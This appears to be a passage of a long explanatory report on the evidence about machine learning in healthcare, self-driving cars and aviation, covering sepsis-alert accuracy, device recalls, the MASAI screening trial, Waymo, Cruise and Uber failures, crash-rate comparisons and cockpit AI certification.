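At the same sensitivity, 7 to 14 percent of the old model's alerts were correct. The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false, and it misses 40 percent of cases at the threshold the researchers chose. Even with local fitting, the two specialist centres, Michigan and Oregon, had lower AUROCs than the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals, probably because their patients were more complex.

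The test also left out some of the patients who became ill fastest. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model flagged there from 60 percent to about 42 percent. These misses may matter less in practice, since staff may already have recognised sepsis in patients who arrived so ill.

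How often alerts are found to be right also depends on whether researchers count each patient once or every score the model produces. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers evaluate sepsis models once per patient. But the model it studied produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse has to deal with an alert when it appears. Wong and colleagues counted each score separately and found that staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the number of alerts considerably but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

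At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues examined a lower threshold, which caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, but only 11 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all patients but 0.75 among those admitted through the emergency department. In 68 percent of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Few of those patients had sepsis, and many were presumably easy to rank as low risk, so the overall AUROC can overstate how well the model performs on admitted patients.

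It was also 0.75 when the team used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. By this measure, the model was noticeably weaker before anyone suspected sepsis, which is when a warning helps most. Neither study can show whether the new version saves lives, because Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from clinicians, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure effects on mortality.

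### Unequal errors and local checks

A model that performs well on average can still make more errors for some groups of patients than for others. Wong and colleagues compared the new sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found no major differences except those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. At Mass General Brigham the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for White patients. The gap by severity was much larger, with an AUROC of 0.95 for emergency patients in a less urgent category and 0.74 for those who needed immediate attention.

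These results are only partly reassuring. The AUROC measures ranking within a group, and two groups with the same AUROC can have different rates of missed cases at the single threshold a hospital uses. A deeper problem is that Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics for them. If staff tend to overlook sepsis in some group, the test counts the overlooked patients as free of sepsis and scores the model as correct when it doesn't flag them.

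Commercial devices often have no reported data on how well they work for different groups of patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices from 1995 to 2023, found demographic information for 4.5 percent and an assessment of bias for 8.7 percent. Among the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, nine reported results by subgroup, and three reported them by race or ethnicity. Of the cardiovascular trials, 42 percent excluded pregnant women, though hospitals may still use the devices on pregnant patients.

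Hospitals therefore have to test the models themselves, and most say they do some testing. According to Chang and colleagues, in 2024, 82 percent of US hospitals with predictive models had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy and 74 percent for bias, and 79 percent had evaluated or monitored at least some after putting them into use. Fewer hospitals had covered all or most of their models, with 71 percent doing so for accuracy, 57 percent for bias and 58 percent after putting them into use. Depending on the question, 15 to 21 percent of hospitals answered "don't know".

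A study in *Health Affairs* used the 2023 round of the same survey and found that 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent for bias, according to MedTech Dive. Chang and colleagues' figures for that year are higher, at 80 percent for accuracy and 73 percent for bias. The studies probably treated partial checks differently, since the *Health Affairs* figures are close to the shares of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models in 2023 (63 percent for accuracy and 44 percent for bias).

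Hospitals that develop their own models are more likely to test them locally, according to the *Health Affairs* study. This is some evidence in favour of customisation, though such hospitals may simply have more analysts. Hospitals may also overstate how much they evaluate, according to the same study. The survey did not measure how good the checks were, so a hospital that compared a few dozen alerts with patient records could give the same answer as one that repeated the Michigan study.

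### What recalls and injury reports can prove

Once a device is in use, recalls and injury reports are the main public signs of trouble. A 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, covered 950 AI devices. According to Reuters, it linked 60 of them, about 6 percent, to 182 recalls, an average of about three each. Reuters also reported that 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

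Early recalls are consistent with companies selling AI devices before testing them enough. But a recall can be a software correction for a fault that has hurt nobody, and the totals do not show whether the faults were in the model or in ordinary code and hardware. The 6 percent recall rate will also rise as the newer devices spend longer in use.

Reuters investigated reports of injuries involving the TruDi system. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. Before then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, describing injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025.

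In most of the injury reports, the system had allegedly shown surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One report described a puncture at the base of a patient's skull, and two described strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients sued in Texas, claiming the AI had contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denied the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, said there was no credible evidence of a causal link and that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and both cases were still open when it published in February 2026.

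Reports about TruDi rose from under three a year to about 25. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI caused the injuries, or even that surgery with the device became more dangerous. Surgeons may have used TruDi in many more operations after 2021, and publicity may have prompted more people to report. To settle both questions, an investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change, a record of whether the machine learning function was on, and logs of the instrument's displayed and actual positions. FDA reports may be incomplete, and the agency does not intend them to establish causes.

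The reports can also understate harm. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* of summary reports, in which a manufacturer combines several incidents. The study covered medical devices in general, not only those with AI. Fifty-seven percent of the reports described an adverse event without identifying a problem with the device or its use. Another 11 percent wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which alone hid nearly 12,000 events.

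Reporting also depends on someone noticing the failure. An artery injured during an operation is hard to overlook, but a sepsis score that wrongly stays low produces no visible malfunction. If the patient dies, staff may have no reason to connect the death with the software, because deaths from sepsis are common. Injury reports are therefore likely to overrepresent surgical devices and underrepresent risk scores.

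### A trial in which AI helped

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems, because chance decides which patients get the AI and researchers count the outcomes in both groups. The MASAI trial tested AI-supported breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported its final results in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

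The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial aimed to show that AI was not meaningfully worse, and its preset limit was 20 percent more interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the AI met the test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI (82 against 93), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

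Other results favoured AI more clearly. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and the improvement was similar across ages and breast densities. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the extra detections did not raise the rate of false alarms. AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, which matters because breast radiologists are in short supply.

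These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers in the AI group. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others may never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. The trial's main outcome was not deaths from breast cancer, so it is unclear how many lives the earlier detection will save.

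MASAI also helps in interpreting the sepsis model's false alarms. Even with a specificity of 98.5 percent, only about 30 percent of the women recalled by radiologists in the AI group had cancer, compared with about 25 percent without AI, because cancer is rare among women who attend screening. A low share of correct alarms is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject a model. Its value depends on how many cases it finds that staff would otherwise have missed, and on how much harm and extra work each false alarm causes.

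Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says that starting mostly requires connecting the software to existing systems. That may be true technically, but the trial tested only one arrangement, in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. A clinic that removed the last human reader, or installed a different product, could not rely on the trial as evidence that its screening was safe.

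## What do the models do in self-driving cars, and what happens when they fail?

The software in a driverless car steers and brakes with nobody in the driver's seat to correct it, whereas a sepsis score affects a patient only if hospital staff act on it. The software is also highly customised, because operators train their models on recordings from their own vehicles, sensors and cities. Two hospitals with the same sepsis product may run different models, but the cars in one operator's fleet mostly run the same software, so a software fault in one car is usually present in thousands.

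### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually divide driving software into a chain of stages. For a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, the chain works like this:

1. Sensors record the scene. Cameras capture colours and signs, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures how fast things are moving.
2. Perception software turns the measurements into a list of objects. Each has a class (pedestrian, cyclist, car), a position and a speed.
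3. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, for example that the pedestrian will probably cross.
4. Planning software compares possible paths and speeds for the car, and selects one that avoids collisions, obeys traffic law and still gets the passenger to the destination.
5. Control software converts the chosen path into steering, accelerator and brake commands.

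Perception depends almost entirely on learned models, because nobody can write rules that recognise pedestrians in all clothing and lighting. Prediction is also mostly learned. Planning often combines learned models with written rules, such as stopping at a red light. Control generally uses conventional engineering. Many operators also give the car a detailed map, which it compares with the sensor data to work out its position.

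In an end-to-end design, a single neural network takes in the sensor data and produces a path or even the control commands. Developers train it largely on recorded human driving. This design avoids a weakness of the chain, where each stage passes on only what its designers thought the next would need. For example, a list of objects may leave out a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder, which helps to predict what the pedestrian will do. But an end-to-end network need not produce a list of objects, so after a crash it is harder to find out whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and drove on. Testing each stage against its own requirements is also harder. Tesla has described its driver assistance system as end-to-end since 2024. Many designs fall between the chain and a single network.

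### Who is driving, and how many cars there are

Driver assistance systems and driverless cars can use similar models, but a driverless car has to handle its own mistakes. Driver assistance software may steer and control the speed, but a human has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. This means the car does all the driving without human intervention, but only in specified areas or conditions, called its operational design domain.

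Companies also test cars intended for driverless service with a human driver on board, but this does not prevent every crash. Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber, had 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas in about five months, all while a driver was monitoring the system, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Federal investigators saw in videos that the cars had merged into other vehicles, failed to slow down behind them and hit stationary objects.

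Waymo has by far the largest driverless fleet in the United States. It has more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and provides about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the cars are in Los Angeles. By the end of June 2026, the fleet had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in the five metropolitan areas that Waymo's safety analysis covers.

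Tesla is growing quickly from a much smaller base. It had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), though not all of them necessarily carry passengers. Tesla offers driverless rides only in Texas and Florida. Amazon's Zoox also operates in the United States, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless fleets in China. Most publicly recorded failures are Waymo's, partly because it drives the most driverless miles in the United States, which publishes recall reports.

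### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 under computer control with one operator on board, according to the *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate.

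In its final report of November 2019, the board used the car's own data to reconstruct the last seconds:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds, the classification switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other". At each switch the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognise that she was steadily crossing the road.
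- 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted a collision. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, the delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car. The car hit her at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. At 43 mph (19.2 metres per second), the car was about 23 metres away when the software predicted the collision. If a car brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d*, its speed *v* at the end follows from its initial speed *v₀*:

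v² = v₀² − 2ad

With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, the speed at impact would have been about 6.8 metres per second, or 15 mph. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual speed would have been somewhat higher. Even so, a pedestrian is much more likely to survive such an impact than one at 39 mph. Braking three seconds earlier would have stopped the car well short of her.

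The wrong classifications need not have been fatal, because an object moving into the car's lane is a reason to brake whatever it is. But Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator was then the last safeguard, but she was looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

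### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, then stopped. Its software misidentified the collision as a minor side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over to avoid blocking traffic. The car therefore moved off again and dragged the woman, trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph.

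Pulling over is sensible if the car has only scraped a door, but extremely dangerous if a person is under it. The rule depended on the software recognising what the car had hit and where the person was, while she was partly out of the sensors' view. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed at the time. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November 2023. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Cruise has since lost its permits for commercial service and for testing without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

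### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, since children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. The company explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

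Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This had not previously caused the early departures. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, which it installed widely in mid-September. With this method, the software sometimes calculated that the stopped car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car out of the way by driving past the bus.

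By Waymo's account, the cars detected the buses, but a change to prediction activated an old planning rule in a situation where it was dangerous. Testing the prediction model alone might not have found the fault, because predictions that are better on average can still cause a worse decision at a later stage.

Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated the software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after the fix was in place. A recall of this kind doesn't require a garage visit and is mainly a formal record of a defect and its correction.

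The incidents continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that was loading children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the software but does not steer. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

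The software first responded correctly, and the human assistant then gave it a wrong answer. But Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer could let the car proceed, and it is unclear what the assistant could see. Human drivers also passed the bus. Six vehicles did so, and the Waymo car was the only one the NTSB described as driverless. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

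On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

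NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the update is serious, but it does not prove that the update had no effect. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period after the update covered most of a year and a growing fleet. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and the update had cut the weekly number by 70 percent, there would still have been about 25 incidents over the next 38 school weeks, a majority of the total. To judge the update, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. The public version of its filing does not show even the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

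Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a car can pass a school bus illegally without receiving a citation, and the buses mostly stop running over the summer. The later incidents show that the hazard continued, but they may have several causes, and the update would not have prevented a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road between that car and a large SUV, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

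Waymo told Fox News that its car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit the girl. It said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both numbers are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driver, because energy rises with the square of speed.

But the comparison starts from the moment the girl appeared, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened its investigation, lists a crossing guard, other children and double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough in those conditions and whether it obeyed the speed limits. A system can be excellent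 at braking fast, which depends mostly on perception and control, but poor at planning decisions such as slowing down in advance near a school.

### Floods and freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood washed the car off the road. The sensors and perception software had detected the danger, but the planning software only slowed the car when it should have stopped it.

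Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It had no finished software fix, so in the interim it narrowed the operational design domain, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars off faster roads that might flood. Despite these limits, two cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta in May, and Waymo suspended service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, the Dallas Observer reports. By October, the company said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio.

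Freeway construction zones have been harder to deal with. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that, in six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced countermeasures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo gave two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software.

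On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, saying its cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, and will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

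Waymo then stopped freeway service everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no finished remedy. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

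Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the construction zones. The absence of injuries may have been partly luck, because people work there on foot, often with only cones between them and the traffic. The repeated incidents also suggest that Waymo had corrected the particular situations it had seen without making the software reliably recognise closed roads in general. This is a common difficulty with learned models, because adding examples of one kind of closure may not help with the next.

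### One fault in thousands of cars

A mistake in self-driving software spreads across a whole fleet, while human drivers mostly don't make the same mistake on the same day. Waymo reported that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect in its recalls involving school buses, floods and construction zones.

A simple model shows what this does to risk. Suppose that *n* cars each have a probability *p* of mishandling some unusual event, and that the correlation between any two cars' errors is *ρ*. The expected number of errors is *np* whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from the expected one, is:

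np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 cars each have a 1 percent chance of error, the expected number of errors is 10. If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is about 3, so 20 errors would be very unusual. If every car behaves identically (ρ = 1), the standard deviation is about 99. There are then usually no errors, but one time in a hundred all 1,000 cars fail together. Real fleets fall in between, because cars running the same software still meet different traffic and weather. The average error rate is the same in all these cases, even though they place very different demands on emergency services.

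Many self-driving cars can run into trouble at once, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 137,000 customers and the traffic lights went out. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but many stopped and waited for remote staff, their fallback when a situation was unclear. This fallback is reasonable for a single car but works poorly when hundreds need help at the same time, and there were too few staff to answer them all. Cars stood still for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and workers had to remove about 60 by hand, according to GSMinfo. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

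Shared software also allows faults to be corrected quickly. Waymo corrected the school-bus fault on more than 3,000 cars within 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. But the fault had spread through the same method of distribution. The fleet drove up to about 18 million miles between the wide release of the faulty version and the end of the corrective update, based on the roughly two million miles a week that NHTSA reported in October 2025. Releasing new software to a small part of the fleet first would reduce that exposure, but a rare fault may not appear until the cars have driven many miles.

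### Do driverless cars crash less than people?

Every published comparison described here found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers overall, but most of the evidence comes from Waymo. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its driverless cars with human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles, and in 2025 they did so over 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both studies. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a third comparison, based on insurance claims, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re.

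The main independent study is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's rate against human drivers |
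|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Crashes injuring pedestrians | 92% lower |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% lower |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% lower |
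| IIHS | about 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 270 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 270 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% lower |

The studies measure different things. An insurance claim depends on who was liable, while Waymo's crash counts include every crash regardless of fault. Many of the miles in one study also appear in others, so the eight favourable rows are not independent confirmations. Tilia Gode and Trent Victor also worked on both the 2025 crash study and the first insurance study, according to the references in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

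Chance is not a plausible explanation for the main result. Waymo's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes, at a reduction of 82 percent, implies about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. If crashes occur randomly at a constant rate, the usual approximation for a 95 percent confidence interval around a count of 185 is:

185 ± 1.96 × √185, or 158 to 212

Dividing this by the expected 1,026 gives a reduction of between 79 and 85 percent. The interval reflects only chance variation in Waymo's own count, with the human benchmark taken as exact. It is much wider for rarer outcomes. For example, if a 95 percent reduction came from three crashes where human drivers would have had 60, the interval would run from about 85 to 99 percent.

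Errors in the human benchmark matter more than chance. Operators must report crashes involving driverless cars to NHTSA, but many people never report minor crashes to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. If Waymo's benchmark were 20 percent too high, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to 78 percent. The benchmark would have to be more than five times the true rate to remove the difference, which seems very unlikely.

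Waymo's cars are newer than the average car on the road, so the insurance study also compared them with recent vehicles that have modern driver assistance. The reductions were still 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for bodily injury.

It is less certain how far the results apply elsewhere. Waymo compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, so its figures provide little evidence about freeways, where it has had much trouble. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo can also suspend service during floods, while people may drive through them to get to work, so the comparison is probably somewhat too favourable to Waymo. In the IIHS study, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers only in Austin. Waymo opened to the public there only in 2025, so the study probably included few miles from the city,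 and the result may be due to chance.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers. The US rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four deaths in 270 million miles, so one or two deaths more or less would change the comparison. The number of miles needed for proof is calculated in a later section.

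Crash rates also leave out most of the failures described above. A car that passes a school bus, enters a construction zone or blocks an ambulance is counted only if it hits something. The Verge Today (2026) makes this point about blocked emergency vehicles, after a Waymo car held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. In safety engineering terms, the crash studies measure harm and the recalls identify hazards, so Waymo's cars could injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still have hazards that the company ought to remove. A low crash rate is good evidence of safety on the roads and in the conditions where the cars have already driven, but weaker evidence of safety with a new software version or on a new type of road.

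### Why Tesla's figures are harder to compare

Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since they started in Austin in mid-2025, according to Texas Public Radio. This claim is narrower than Waymo's injury figures, which include crashes regardless of who caused them. If another driver hit a driverless taxi from behind and injured its passenger, Waymo would count the crash, but Tesla's claim could still be true.

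A count of zero also means little without the number of miles. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers in its five metropolitan areas would be involved in an injury crash about once every 260,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet could easily drive 200,000 miles without an injury crash by luck, but ten million miles without one would be remarkable. Tesla had only 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas as late as May 2026, so its fleet probably drove few miles for much of the period since mid-2025. In the first months, Tesla employees also rode in the cars to monitor them, so those miles are not evidence of how the cars perform alone.

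Tesla has far more data on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver assistance system in its customers' cars. But those figures measure the software and the human together. If a driver grabs the wheel to avoid a cyclist, the mile is recorded as crash-free, even though the software alone might have hit the cyclist. Drivers also choose when to use the system, and may prefer freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than in cities. Tesla has usually counted crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, whereas national totals based on police reports include many milder ones.

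Tesla has also given outsiders less to check than Waymo has. In 2025, Tesla had the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes removed from the public federal data as confidential business information, while Waymo's were available. For a fair comparison, Tesla would have to publish the miles its cars drove without a supervisor on board, by city and road type, and every crash on those miles, regardless of fault. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

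## What do the models do in aviation, and what would a failure mean?

Airliners crash so rarely that even a new component that hardly ever fails could noticeably worsen their safety record. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. The average for 2021 to 2025 was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. If every airliner carried a machine learning model that caused a fatal crash once in ten million flights, the model would add about four fatal accidents a year to a recent average of six.

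IATA also publishes fatality risk, which adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident and gives the total per million flights. A crash with no survivors counts as one and a crash that kills half the people on board counts as a half, whatever the size of the aircraft. The risk was 0.06 in 2024, 0.17 in 2025 and 0.12 on average over five years. The National Academies cite 0.11 for 2022, but IATA has since revised its past figures, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. A small number of accidents almost tripled the risk in a year, so a year or two of accident statistics cannot show whether a new component is safe.

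### What is in service and what is still on trial

Machine learning already supports many airline operations, but mostly not in safety-critical roles, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. A maintenance model, for example, uses sensor records from past flights to predict when a pump or valve will wear out, so that mechanics can replace it early. Other models help plan crews or forecast storms. Errors in any of these models usually cost the airline money, for example by delaying a flight or leading mechanics to replace a part too soon. A maintenance model becomes more critical if the airline relies on it instead of a routine inspection, because an aircraft could then take off with a fault that nobody has looked for.

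In air traffic control, speech recognition can turn a controller's spoken instructions into text, which software can compare with what the pilot reads back. Such a model needs local adjustment because accents, place names and phrases differ between airports. In the MALORCA research project, the German Aerospace Center used recordings from Prague and Vienna to adapt a model to the controllers there. Other models predict whether two aircraft will come too close. Conventional software already warns controllers of such conflicts, and the learned versions appear to be mostly in research and trials.

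PilotEye, by the Swiss company Daedalean, is the best-documented attempt to put a neural network into a civil cockpit. It uses cameras to spot other aircraft and shows them to the pilot, who decides what to do. The pilots' association AOPA gives the example of a glider that does not broadcast its position, which a camera could detect before either pilot saw the other.

Daedalean applied in December 2021 to have PilotEye approved, and planned for approval in 2023. In June 2025, the trade publication AIN (2025) reported that US and European regulators had completed two of four audits and that certification was likely at the end of 2025. The system was still in certification that October, according to AOPA. Destinus, another aerospace company, then bought Daedalean for $225 million (Aerospace Testing International, *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean*, 2026).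 There is no known announcement that regulators have approved PilotEye.

Developers are also testing vision-based landing and navigation. Daedalean has tested a landing system with the helicopter maker Leonardo, according to an earlier article by AIN (2025). In an interview with Vertical, a helicopter magazine, the company described a 130-kilometre flight in a Bell OH-58 helicopter during which its system worked out the aircraft's position from the terrain below, without satellite navigation. A backup for satellite navigation would be useful, since IATA counted 193 percent more reports of faked satellite signals in 2025 than in 2023. But these are the company's own accounts, and a successful flight is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

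Pilots may also get software that helps them compare options in an emergency. Developers demonstrated one such system at a 2026 conference of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose AI rules are still a proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

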